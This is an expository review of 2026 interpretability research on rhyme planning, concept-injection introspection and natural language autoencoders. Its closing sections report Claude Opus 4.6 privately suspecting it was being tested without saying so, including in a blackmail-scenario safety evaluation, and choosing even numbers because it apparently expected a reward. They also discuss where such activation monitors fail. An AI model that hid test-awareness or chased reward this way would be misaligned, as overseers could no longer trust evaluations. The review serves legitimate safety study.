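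Gemma 2 2B could also store the rhyme at both the last word and the line break, and use the copy at the last word when the two disagree. Gemma 3 27B seems to have two usable copies. When Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to only one of these positions, it still rhymed well, but when they blocked both, it could not. The same test would be quick to run on Gemma 2 2B. If the model stopped rhyming when only its attention to the last word was blocked, the line break would hold no usable copy.

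Improvisation is the simplest explanation for the smallest models, and it fits the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3, where the model retrieves the rhyme from earlier text near the end of the line. An earlier version of Jacopin's paper presented improvisation as a finding. After reviewers criticized this, the current version reports only that the study did not recover a plan. This caution is justified because an inactive line break rules out a plan only at that position, and Maar and colleagues have some evidence that the coming rhyme affects word choice even in small models.

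| Experiment | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Strong preparation for the new rhyme in Qwen3 up to 14B | Weak preparation, or planning over a few words |
| Maar and colleagues, 23 models | A second line whose words are unrelated to the rhyme | Improvising and stopping when a rhyme fits |
| Jacopin, steering whole lines | "Say this word" features acting as plans at the line break | Plans in other features |
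| Jacopin, patching | A plan at the line break of Gemma 2 2B that sets more than 1.4% of rhymes | A plan at another token |
| Ma and Rui, patching | Size alone making models use the line break | An effect of size within the Gemma family |

### The experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would patch activations at the line break and test whether the model writes towards the new rhyme. Gemma 3 suits this test because its 27-billion-parameter model uses the activations at the line break, while its 12-billion-parameter model does not. A researcher would patch in the line-break activations from a poem with a different rhyme, have the model write a line of fixed length, and then delete the first line and the last word. An unpatched model would then complete the remaining words. If it produced the new rhyme more often than it did when completing an ordinary line, the patched activations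 would have shaped the line as well as its ending. Otherwise, the model would only be storing the rhyme at the line break for use at the end of the line.

Maar and colleagues partly tested whether a model plans its rhymes ahead. When they steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break, the rest of the line pointed to the new rhyme almost as well as when they steered at the last word. But they did not fix the length of the line, so the model could still have improvised and ended the line when a rhyming word fit. They also steered with a vector averaged over many lines, whereas a patch from a matched poem would change little except the rhyme.

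So far, the evidence from Gemma 3 27B supports Jacopin's second claim, that the line break matters, but not the idea that the model has chosen a particular word by then. A further study could look for features for particular words, such as "rabbit", at the line break. Public autoencoders exist for this model, and Karne used them to study Serbian. Finding such features and showing that they influence the next line would reproduce all three of Jacopin's claims in an open model.

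For Claude, the evidence still comes only from Anthropic. In May 2026, the company published another tool, which trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions show that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it writes the word. This extends the finding to a newer model and a different method. However, the model that writes the descriptions can also rhyme. If the activations represent only a carrot and the sound of "grab it", that model could produce "rabbit" even though Claude had not planned it.

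The failures in small models are very weak evidence against the Haiku result, because such models may well lack a mechanism that a larger one has. The results on Gemma 3 27B are modest evidence for it, because two teams using different methods found that this unrelated model also passes information about its rhyme through the line break. Anthropic could add much stronger evidence by running Ma and Rui's patching test on a Claude model. The test requires only a handful of prompts and no transcoder, and the company could publish the percentages without revealing anything about the weights.

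## Whether models notice concepts injected into their activations

Another way to find out what a model represents is to ask it. The answers are hard to trust, because the model's training data includes many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, which it can imitate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) got around this by injecting a known concept into Claude's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Five teams have since run versions of the experiment on open-weight models. They confirmed that some models can report an injection, but they disagree about whether this counts as introspection.

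### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey started with 50 random words, such as "bread", "dust" and "secrecy". For each word, he recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the model answered a request like "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

v_bread = h_bread − average of h for other words

Subtracting the average removes what the requests have in common, such as asking for information. If h_bread were (5, 3) and the average were (4, 1), the concept vector would be (1, 2).

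In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought was about. Lindsey steered the model with the concept vector from just before this question until the end of the reply, and examined what the model reported about itself.

Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

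- It said that the model had noticed an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.
- It was coherent.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other seven commercial Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one, so the underlying false positive rate is probably below 3% by the rule of three.

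At low injection strengths, the model usually detected nothing. At high strengths, it often produced garbled text or wrote about the concept without recognising that it had been injected. With "ocean" injected, one reply denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the model's reports of detecting injected concepts. Injection might make the model say yes to everything, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The share of yes answers did not rise. The model might also claim a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. When he invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of 50 injections.

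Lindsey used the same vectors in two further experiments. In one, he injected the vector for an unrelated word while Claude read a sentence. Claude could often name the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence when asked. In the other, he put a random word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, Claude more often claimed it had meant to say the word.

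### What Lindsey claimed

Lindsey's definition requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to be inferred from the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, not simply translate the state into words. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

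Asking whether the model detects an injection makes this shortcut harder, because a tendency to say "bread" does not directly produce a "yes". But Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the last condition.

He also stresses that models usually fail, that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised, and that injection is unlike anything that happens in normal use. Claude often added details, such as how the thought felt, that the experiment could not check and Claude may have made up. The study does not address whether Claude has subjective experience.

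### A signal that the answers hide

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by injecting a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The text of that exchange was the same with and without injection, so the model could detect the concept only through the attention keys and values it had stored for the earlier tokens.

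Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of collecting replies. Without added information in the prompt, injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. Detecting that difference with 80% power by counting replies would take roughly 39,000 replies in each condition. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states and the abstract of Lindsey's study, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

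The signal was much stronger inside the model than in its answers. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the model stopped there. The difference between injected and normal runs appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layer 60 and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. A test based only on the model's answers would have missed most of it.

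The researchers also ran smaller tests on two larger models. To measure accuracy, they averaged the shares of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. The explanatory document helped Qwen2.5-72B reach 88.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which means Llama was about 24 percentage points less likely to answer yes with an injection than without one. Someone who tested Llama only with the best prompt for Qwen would have wrongly concluded that Llama could not detect injections.

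Injection shifted answers to clear factual control questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted answers to those the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, this was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Part of the shift on the injection question may therefore occur because injection changes answers the model is unsure of.

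### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats the original experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. It expands Lindsey's list of 50 words to 821 and injects each word at many layers and strengths. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across layers, averaged over strengths and counting only coherent replies.

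| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest rate of naming the right concept | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest rate of naming the right concept | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |

Qwen produced no false positives in 30 trials without an injection, and Llama produced none in 50. With so few trials, the true false positive rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The detection rates at layer 30 are far above these limits, but those at the weakest layers are not.

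When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word, since Qwen answers "Name a word" with "apple" 97% of the time even without an injection. Llama almost never does this, so its frequent "apple" guesses are harder to explain. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

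Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The models then produce the right word because the steering itself pushes them to talk about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people often make up explanations for their behaviour after the fact.

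The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the grading instructions counted any word related to the injected concept as correct. For example, "weather" was a correct answer for "lightning". Only unrelated guesses could therefore count as wrong. The dominance of a single word among the wrong guesses is still striking, because a model that partly recognised the concepts should have produced more varied errors.

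Another experiment on Qwen avoids the grading problem because the researchers searched the replies for the exact word. They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the reply. Detection rates hardly changed, but with injection at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often. The right word also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, it first appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for the wrong word "apple". This is what one would expect if Qwen first reports an injection and the continued injection then steers it towards the right word.

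Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about which concept was injected in their smaller Qwen model. When they asked it to choose from a list of nine concepts and read the answer from an intermediate layer, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Those figures come from the best of 24 prompts. Prompts that improved detection in this model also tended to improve identification, but the two larger models showed no significant correlation between them. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about the concept can persist in a model without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

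### Models that also say yes to absurd questions

Lindsey's control questions were unrelated to the experiment, and Lederman and Mahowald also found little general tendency to answer yes to questions of this kind. They then tried questions that closely resembled the original prompt. In one, they told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and asked whether he was doing so now. With no concept injected into its own activations, Qwen always answered no. With one injected at layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. At the same settings, it answered that it could feel hands in 29%.

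Qwen reported injected thoughts at these settings more often than either of these rates, so the tendency to accept strange claims cannot explain all of the detections. It could explain a substantial share of them, and a control with only ordinary factual questions would not have revealed this.

In a third control, Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and Llama while asking them whether another model had received an injection. Qwen and Llama had read a transcript in which a researcher asked that model about injected thoughts, but the transcript didn't show whether it had received any. At many layers, they said yes about the other model as often as they did about themselves, which suggests that their reports at those layers are not genuine detections.

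At some early layers, the models said yes much more often when asked about themselves than about another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states and did not just infer an injection. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they gave Qwen an equally long prompt about itself, it reported injections about as rarely as it had for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose but often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. Lederman and Mahowald now have much less confidence in their earlier interpretation.

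The problem is worse in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) measured how far injection shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers from "No" towards "Yes". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift on the question about injected thoughts was almost identical to the shift on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, with a correlation of 0.999. For this model, the yes-or-no question therefore measured only a bias towards "Yes".

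They therefore designed two tests that such a bias cannot affect. In the first, they showed the model several numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. In the second, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. With five sentences and the best layer and strength, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model found the right sentence about 88% of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter model about 65%. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance (20%).

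These peak figures are far from typical. In a version with ten sentences, Llama 8B reached 100% at the best settings but averaged 16.8% across all settings, compared with 10% for guessing. Its average on the strength comparison was 44.1%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

The successes may also have a simpler explanation. An injection could make the model's attention heads weight one sentence more heavily, so that the model gives that sentence's number in answer to almost any question. One test would be to keep the same injection but ask which sentence is the most boring. If the model still chose the injected sentence, its answers would not depend on recognising an injection.

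### The mechanism in Gemma 3

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the model that produce reports of injected concepts. The study is not fully independent of the original, since it came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and Lindsey and Ameisen are co-authors. But the models, transcoders and code are public, so anyone can check the results.

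Most of the experiments tested 500 concepts on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When a concept was injected at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials, with no false positives. Both this model and Qwen3-235B had moderate detection rates and no false positives with three differently worded prompts. When the prompt only asked whether they noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injection, the models had more false positives and fewer detections.

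The ability depends on post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Lindsey had similarly found that none of the Claude base models he tested correctly reported injections more often than they falsely reported them.

To find out which kind of later training matters, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1, whose developers published copies from each stage. Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers also trained the pre-DPO copy in different ways. The last column gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

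| Training | Source | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example replies | Published copy | −11.5 |
| DPO | Published copy | +9.8 |
| Further fine-tuning on only the preferred replies | Macar and colleagues | −13.5 |
| DPO | Macar and colleagues | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | Macar and colleagues | −21.8 |

A negative difference means the model claimed an injection more often when there was none. Training pairs from any single subject area were enough for the ability to appear, so the model does not seem to learn detection from examples about introspection. Much of the improvement comes from fewer false positives, so preference training may mainly teach the model to say no unless something disturbs it.

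The circuit in Gemma fits this idea. Macar and colleagues identified "gate" features in later layers that push the model towards "No". Many of them are active before or during negative answers in ordinary text. The gates are most active without an injection and weaken as the injection gets stronger. Earlier features, called "evidence carriers", respond to the injection and suppress the gates.

A small invented example shows how two kinds of feature can detect a disturbance in either direction. Let x be the size of a push along one direction in the residual stream. One carrier responds to positive pushes, another to negative ones, and both suppress the gate g:

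a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

g = max(0, 3 − a − b)

Without a push, g is 3, and a push of either 2 or −2 lowers it to 1. If the model outputs "No" whenever g is above 2, both pushes change the answer to "Yes". A simpler mechanism that responded directly to x would detect only one of the two pushes.

The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in one direction and then in the other. Gemma reported an injection both times for 23.3% of pairs. This is good evidence that detection does not come only from some concept vectors happening to point towards "Yes".

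The researchers also reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal values during an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected values without injecting a concept, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The drop in detection is partly a consequence of how they chose the gates, because resetting features that promote "No" should make "No" more likely. The more informative finding is that many kinds of injected concepts turn these features off.

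The evidence for individual carriers is weaker. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. The role of attention is also unclear. Several of these studies found that models can detect injections considerably better than their ordinary answers indicate.

If the gates promote negative answers in general, suppressing them could also make a model accept other strange claims, as Qwen did with the hands and the cow. Researchers could test this in Gemma by suppressing the gates while asking about the cow. If the model said yes about as often as it reported injected thoughts, the circuit would be a general check on unlikely claims, not a specific one for injections.

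### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the original experiment does not show whether a model detects that someone changed its activations or only that something is unusual. Both are true on every injection trial and false on every normal trial, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would get the same score.

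They therefore added a third condition, in which they left the activations unchanged and put a series of statements in the prompt, such as one saying that the model was obsessed with a certain concept and had to mention it in every reply. The model still had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought. The table shows how often three of the models claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Only the prompt changed |
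|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when only the prompt had changed as when a concept was actually injected. Llama 8B had many false positives and reported injections about equally often in those two conditions. Qwen2.5-72B never reported a real injection, so it did not reproduce the original effect. Qwen3-32B reproduced the effect with one wording of the prompt but not with another.

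The researchers then gave the models a third option, to report a manipulated prompt. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40.2% of real injections and mistook 37.6% for prompt manipulations. It mistook 17.3% of manipulated prompts for injections and correctly identified 27.7%. When Llama reported any interference, it therefore identified it as an injection in 52% of cases with a real injection and 38% of cases where only the prompt had changed. That is at best a weak ability to tell the two apart, and the results varied widely between concepts. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

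Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they wrongly told the model in some prompts that the researcher had changed its weights. The model did about as well as when they correctly mentioned its activations, so it apparently could not tell what kind of change had taken place.

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires two things. The model's report must depend on internal information that the input does not provide, which injection guarantees. The model must also represent something about its own representations, which correct answers alone cannot establish. In their example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would reliably detect injections without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They conclude that even success with three options would not be enough, and that researchers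 also need evidence about the model's internal organisation.

Their experiment has weaknesses. In Llama 70B, they got the best results by injecting at layer 2 of 80. An injection that early is close to changing the words the model reads, so it is hard to distinguish from a manipulated prompt. In Gemma, they used layer 8 for the two-option test and detected far fewer injections than Macar and colleagues did at layer 37. Qwen2.5-72B may also have failed because of the test, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a strong signal in the same model when they measured probabilities with a helpful prompt.

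The manipulated prompt is also a strange comparison. If a researcher tells a model that it cannot stop thinking about volcanoes and then asks whether someone has put a thought in its mind, "yes" is a reasonable answer in ordinary English. Gemma might answer "yes" because of what the prompt says, but detect real injections through a different mechanism. Both teams studied Gemma 3 27B, so researchers could check whether the manipulated prompt turns off the same gates as an injection. If it does, the case for a general anomaly detector would be much stronger.

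Lindsey's own definition provides the best reply to the philosophical objection. It does not require a model to know that someone changed its activations. The model need only recognize one property of a thought, such as that it is unusual in the context. By this standard, detecting an anomaly in one's own state can be introspection, so a "content-agnostic" mechanism could qualify.

However, this reply works only if the model represents the anomaly as a fact about its own state. The confusion with manipulated prompts suggests that some open models may represent only that something is odd. Lindsey found that Claude could repeat a sentence and also name a word injected during it, which is some evidence that Claude distinguishes text from its internal states. But the steering could also have directly caused Claude to name the word.

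Singh and colleagues object that the phrase "introspective awareness" invites readers to assume introspection in the strong sense, though they do not accuse Lindsey of claiming it. More data will not settle the part of the dispute that concerns definitions. But whether models can distinguish changes to their activations from oddities in their input is a factual question, and so far the open models have mostly failed to do so.

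### What remains unknown about Claude

The replications confirm the behaviour Lindsey described. Several open models from different developers report an injected thought much more often when a concept has been injected than when none has, so the evidence no longer depends on trusting Anthropic. They also narrow its interpretation, because in these models part of the effect comes from a tendency to accept strange claims, and naming the right concept seems to depend partly on continued injection.

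It is unclear how much of this applies to Claude. Its 20% rate cannot be compared directly with the open models' detection rates because it counts only trials in which Claude also named the right concept. Lindsey kept injecting the concept throughout the reply, so Claude might have arrived at the right word the same way Qwen did. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt would show whether it did.

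Claude may also guess. Lindsey tested a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and it sometimes reported thoughts when he had injected nothing. It named "apple" and "elephant" most often. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, it reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible pattern, which he suspects it made up.

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, but outsiders can run the condition in which only the prompt changes, which requires only text, on any Claude model the company still offers. If Claude often claimed an injection under that prompt, its reports would be no more specific to injections than Gemma's. If it rarely did, the objection that it detects any kind of oddity would be much weaker for Claude than for the open models.

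## Claims about one deployed model

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested and did not say so. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, that behaviour is weak evidence of how it will treat customers. Studying another model cannot show whether Opus 4.6 had this suspicion. But outsiders can test natural language autoencoders, the tool on which Anthropic based both this claim and its report that Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes.

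### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. Both models in a pair start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original vector. Training minimises the average squared error:

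L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to h. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

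An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write summaries of what it imagined a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Training both halves on these summaries brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

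Descriptions can be false even when the FVE is high. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it suspects a test and (0, 1) when it does not. A verbaliser could describe the first as "ordinary chat" and the second as "a test". If the reconstructor had learned the same reversed code, every reconstruction would be exact and the FVE would be 1. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

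Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a reversed label would probably survive translation. The main protections against reversed labels are the first stage of training, in which words have their ordinary meanings, and a penalty for drifting too far from that stage. The tool therefore reflects some of Claude's guesses about what language models think.

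### How Anthropic checked the descriptions

The researchers used five tasks in which they knew what information the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these scores are not evidence that the tool finds anything beyond the text.

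The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements were true more often when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. By comparing descriptions with the passage, the researchers could check only statements about the text, not statements about what the model was thinking.

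For several individual cases, they corroborated the descriptions by other methods:

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the word at the line break | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steering with the difference changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Answered an English message in Russian | It took the user for a native Russian speaker | Some training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
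| Reported 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 | An attribution graph showed that it attended more to its earlier answer than to the tool's |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It knew that even numbers earned a reward | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than a random vector did |

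The Russian case is the most convincing, because the faulty training data existed whether or not the tool worked. Outside checking can be hard even when it requires only text. In the last case, Opus 4.6's preference for even numbers depended on small details of how the researchers ran the model, and they could not reproduce it through the public service.

### The evidence that Opus 4.6 suspected tests

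In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happened, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and used an automated grader to check their descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one description contained such a reference. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's responses never mentioned suspecting a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, two counted as test-aware,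 and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Because one flagged description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware, small grading errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware even if none were. At one in 100, the figure would be 39%. The coding transcripts suggest an error rate near one in 1,000, but the rate may be higher for exam questions, which look much more like tests than everyday coding does. Some of the descriptions that counted, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", show only that the model recognised a type of question, not that it believed it was being tested.

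Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so they checked whether their measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on real use. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. The measure also rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

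In the first two checks, as with the planned rhyme, the verbaliser could supply the idea itself, a risk that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. It might read from the activation that the text involves an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, and infer that the scenario is artificial. More realistic prompts would lower the measure in that case too. Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. The drop under negative steering suggests that Opus 4.6 represented something related to testing.

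The tool can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, the model's output expressed suspicion in more transcripts than the tool flagged, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to those statements did not include it. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

### Tests of the released tool

Anthropic's *NLA Models* collection includes trained autoencoders for open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. This saves outsiders a large expense, since the reinforcement learning for Gemma alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

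The most encouraging outside result comes from models fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a known secret word without ever saying it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The subtraction removes much of the information that both models take from the text, so this is evidence that the tool can find information added by fine-tuning.

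Other results suggest that the descriptions usually summarise the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Anurin, who gave descriptions from one model's verbaliser to another model's reconstructor. The swap reduced reconstruction quality by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In Gemma, where that training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71, a loss of this size would leave it between 0.51 and 0.64. If a second model can use most of a description, most of it is probably about the text available to both models. The paper therefore does not treat matching a description to the right conversation as evidence of access to anything beyond the transcript.

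In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and found that false statements and bad writing increased during training. Anthropic had also found that the writing got worse, but that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Two descriptions can fit quite different sets of activations and still earn the same reward, because the reconstructor makes only one guess. Their alternative rewards a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations that fit it. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in false statements.

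*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a small study by jaisood, found that the autoencoders' descriptions can mention something that influenced a model but do not show whether it changed the answer. So even if Opus 4.6 did suspect a test, the descriptions may not show whether it would have blackmailed Kyle if it hadn't.

An outsider could directly test whether the tool can detect suspicion. They could fine-tune Gemma to treat a harmless phrase, such as "blue umbrella", as the sign of a test, then apply the released verbaliser, which has had no such training, to the fine-tuned model. If the descriptions mentioned testing whenever the phrase appeared, the verbaliser could not have inferred the connection from the text. This would make the Opus result more credible, but it would still not show what Opus 4.6 believed.

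### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, is one matrix per layer. It cannot reason about a scenario as a verbaliser can, so it is less able to invent details. The lens averages its estimates over many contexts. If a direction makes "seven" more likely in one context and equally less likely in another, the effects cancel and the lens does not detect it. The averaging leaves concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

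Anthropic used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither. When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud". The commentary also reports signs that the model could tell when its ethics were being tested. This evidence makes the Opus 4.6 claim somewhat more plausible, but it concerns a different Claude model and still comes from Anthropic's experiments.

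Outsiders can repeat the method with little compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model for the same commentary. The *JLence* project rebuilt the lens from scratch on a single Mac and ran it on Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the directions the lens finds persist across tokens and contexts much more than random directions do. But random directions are a weak baseline. On one measure in Qwen3-14B, the directions along which activations vary most did as well as the lens after the first five.

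Ayonrinde and Lindsey have also released code for their improved lens and a demonstration of it on an open Qwen model. The lens fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" Anthropic reported that oracles could uncover secrets in fine-tuned models, including the hidden word in a Taboo game. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on more realistic safety tasks, mainly with Qwen3-32B.

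| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a user's stated preference swayed the answer (0.5 is guessing) | 0.60 from the whole response | 0.77 for a simple probe |
| Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem | Mostly "10" or "12", whatever the problem | None |
| Explain why the model is about to reconsider, in 2,300 cases | About 10% specific and correct, or 5% without those that a language model could get from the preceding text | 0 of 181 for a language model given only the same tokens |
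| Choose the reason from four options, in 15 questions | 66% | 47% for a language model given the same tokens |

The probe's score is probably too high, because the researchers tested it on its own training data. The multiple-choice advantage is about three questions out of 15, which could easily be chance.

In the most informative test, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen logic and maths problems with or without a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They inserted identical words into both responses at the chosen point, so only the activations could indicate that the fact was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

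Many of the oracle's apparent successes may come from text inversion, or recovering nearby words from the activations. When the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to give it a new reason for reconsidering, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all eight, it repeated a keyword from just before the point they examined. An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. In an experiment on politically censored topics, an oracle did at least as well without any activations.

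The oracles did detect a weak push towards pirate language before it appeared in the model's output. The researchers remain optimistic about the general approach and suggest training oracles on reasoning transcripts and teaching them to express uncertainty.

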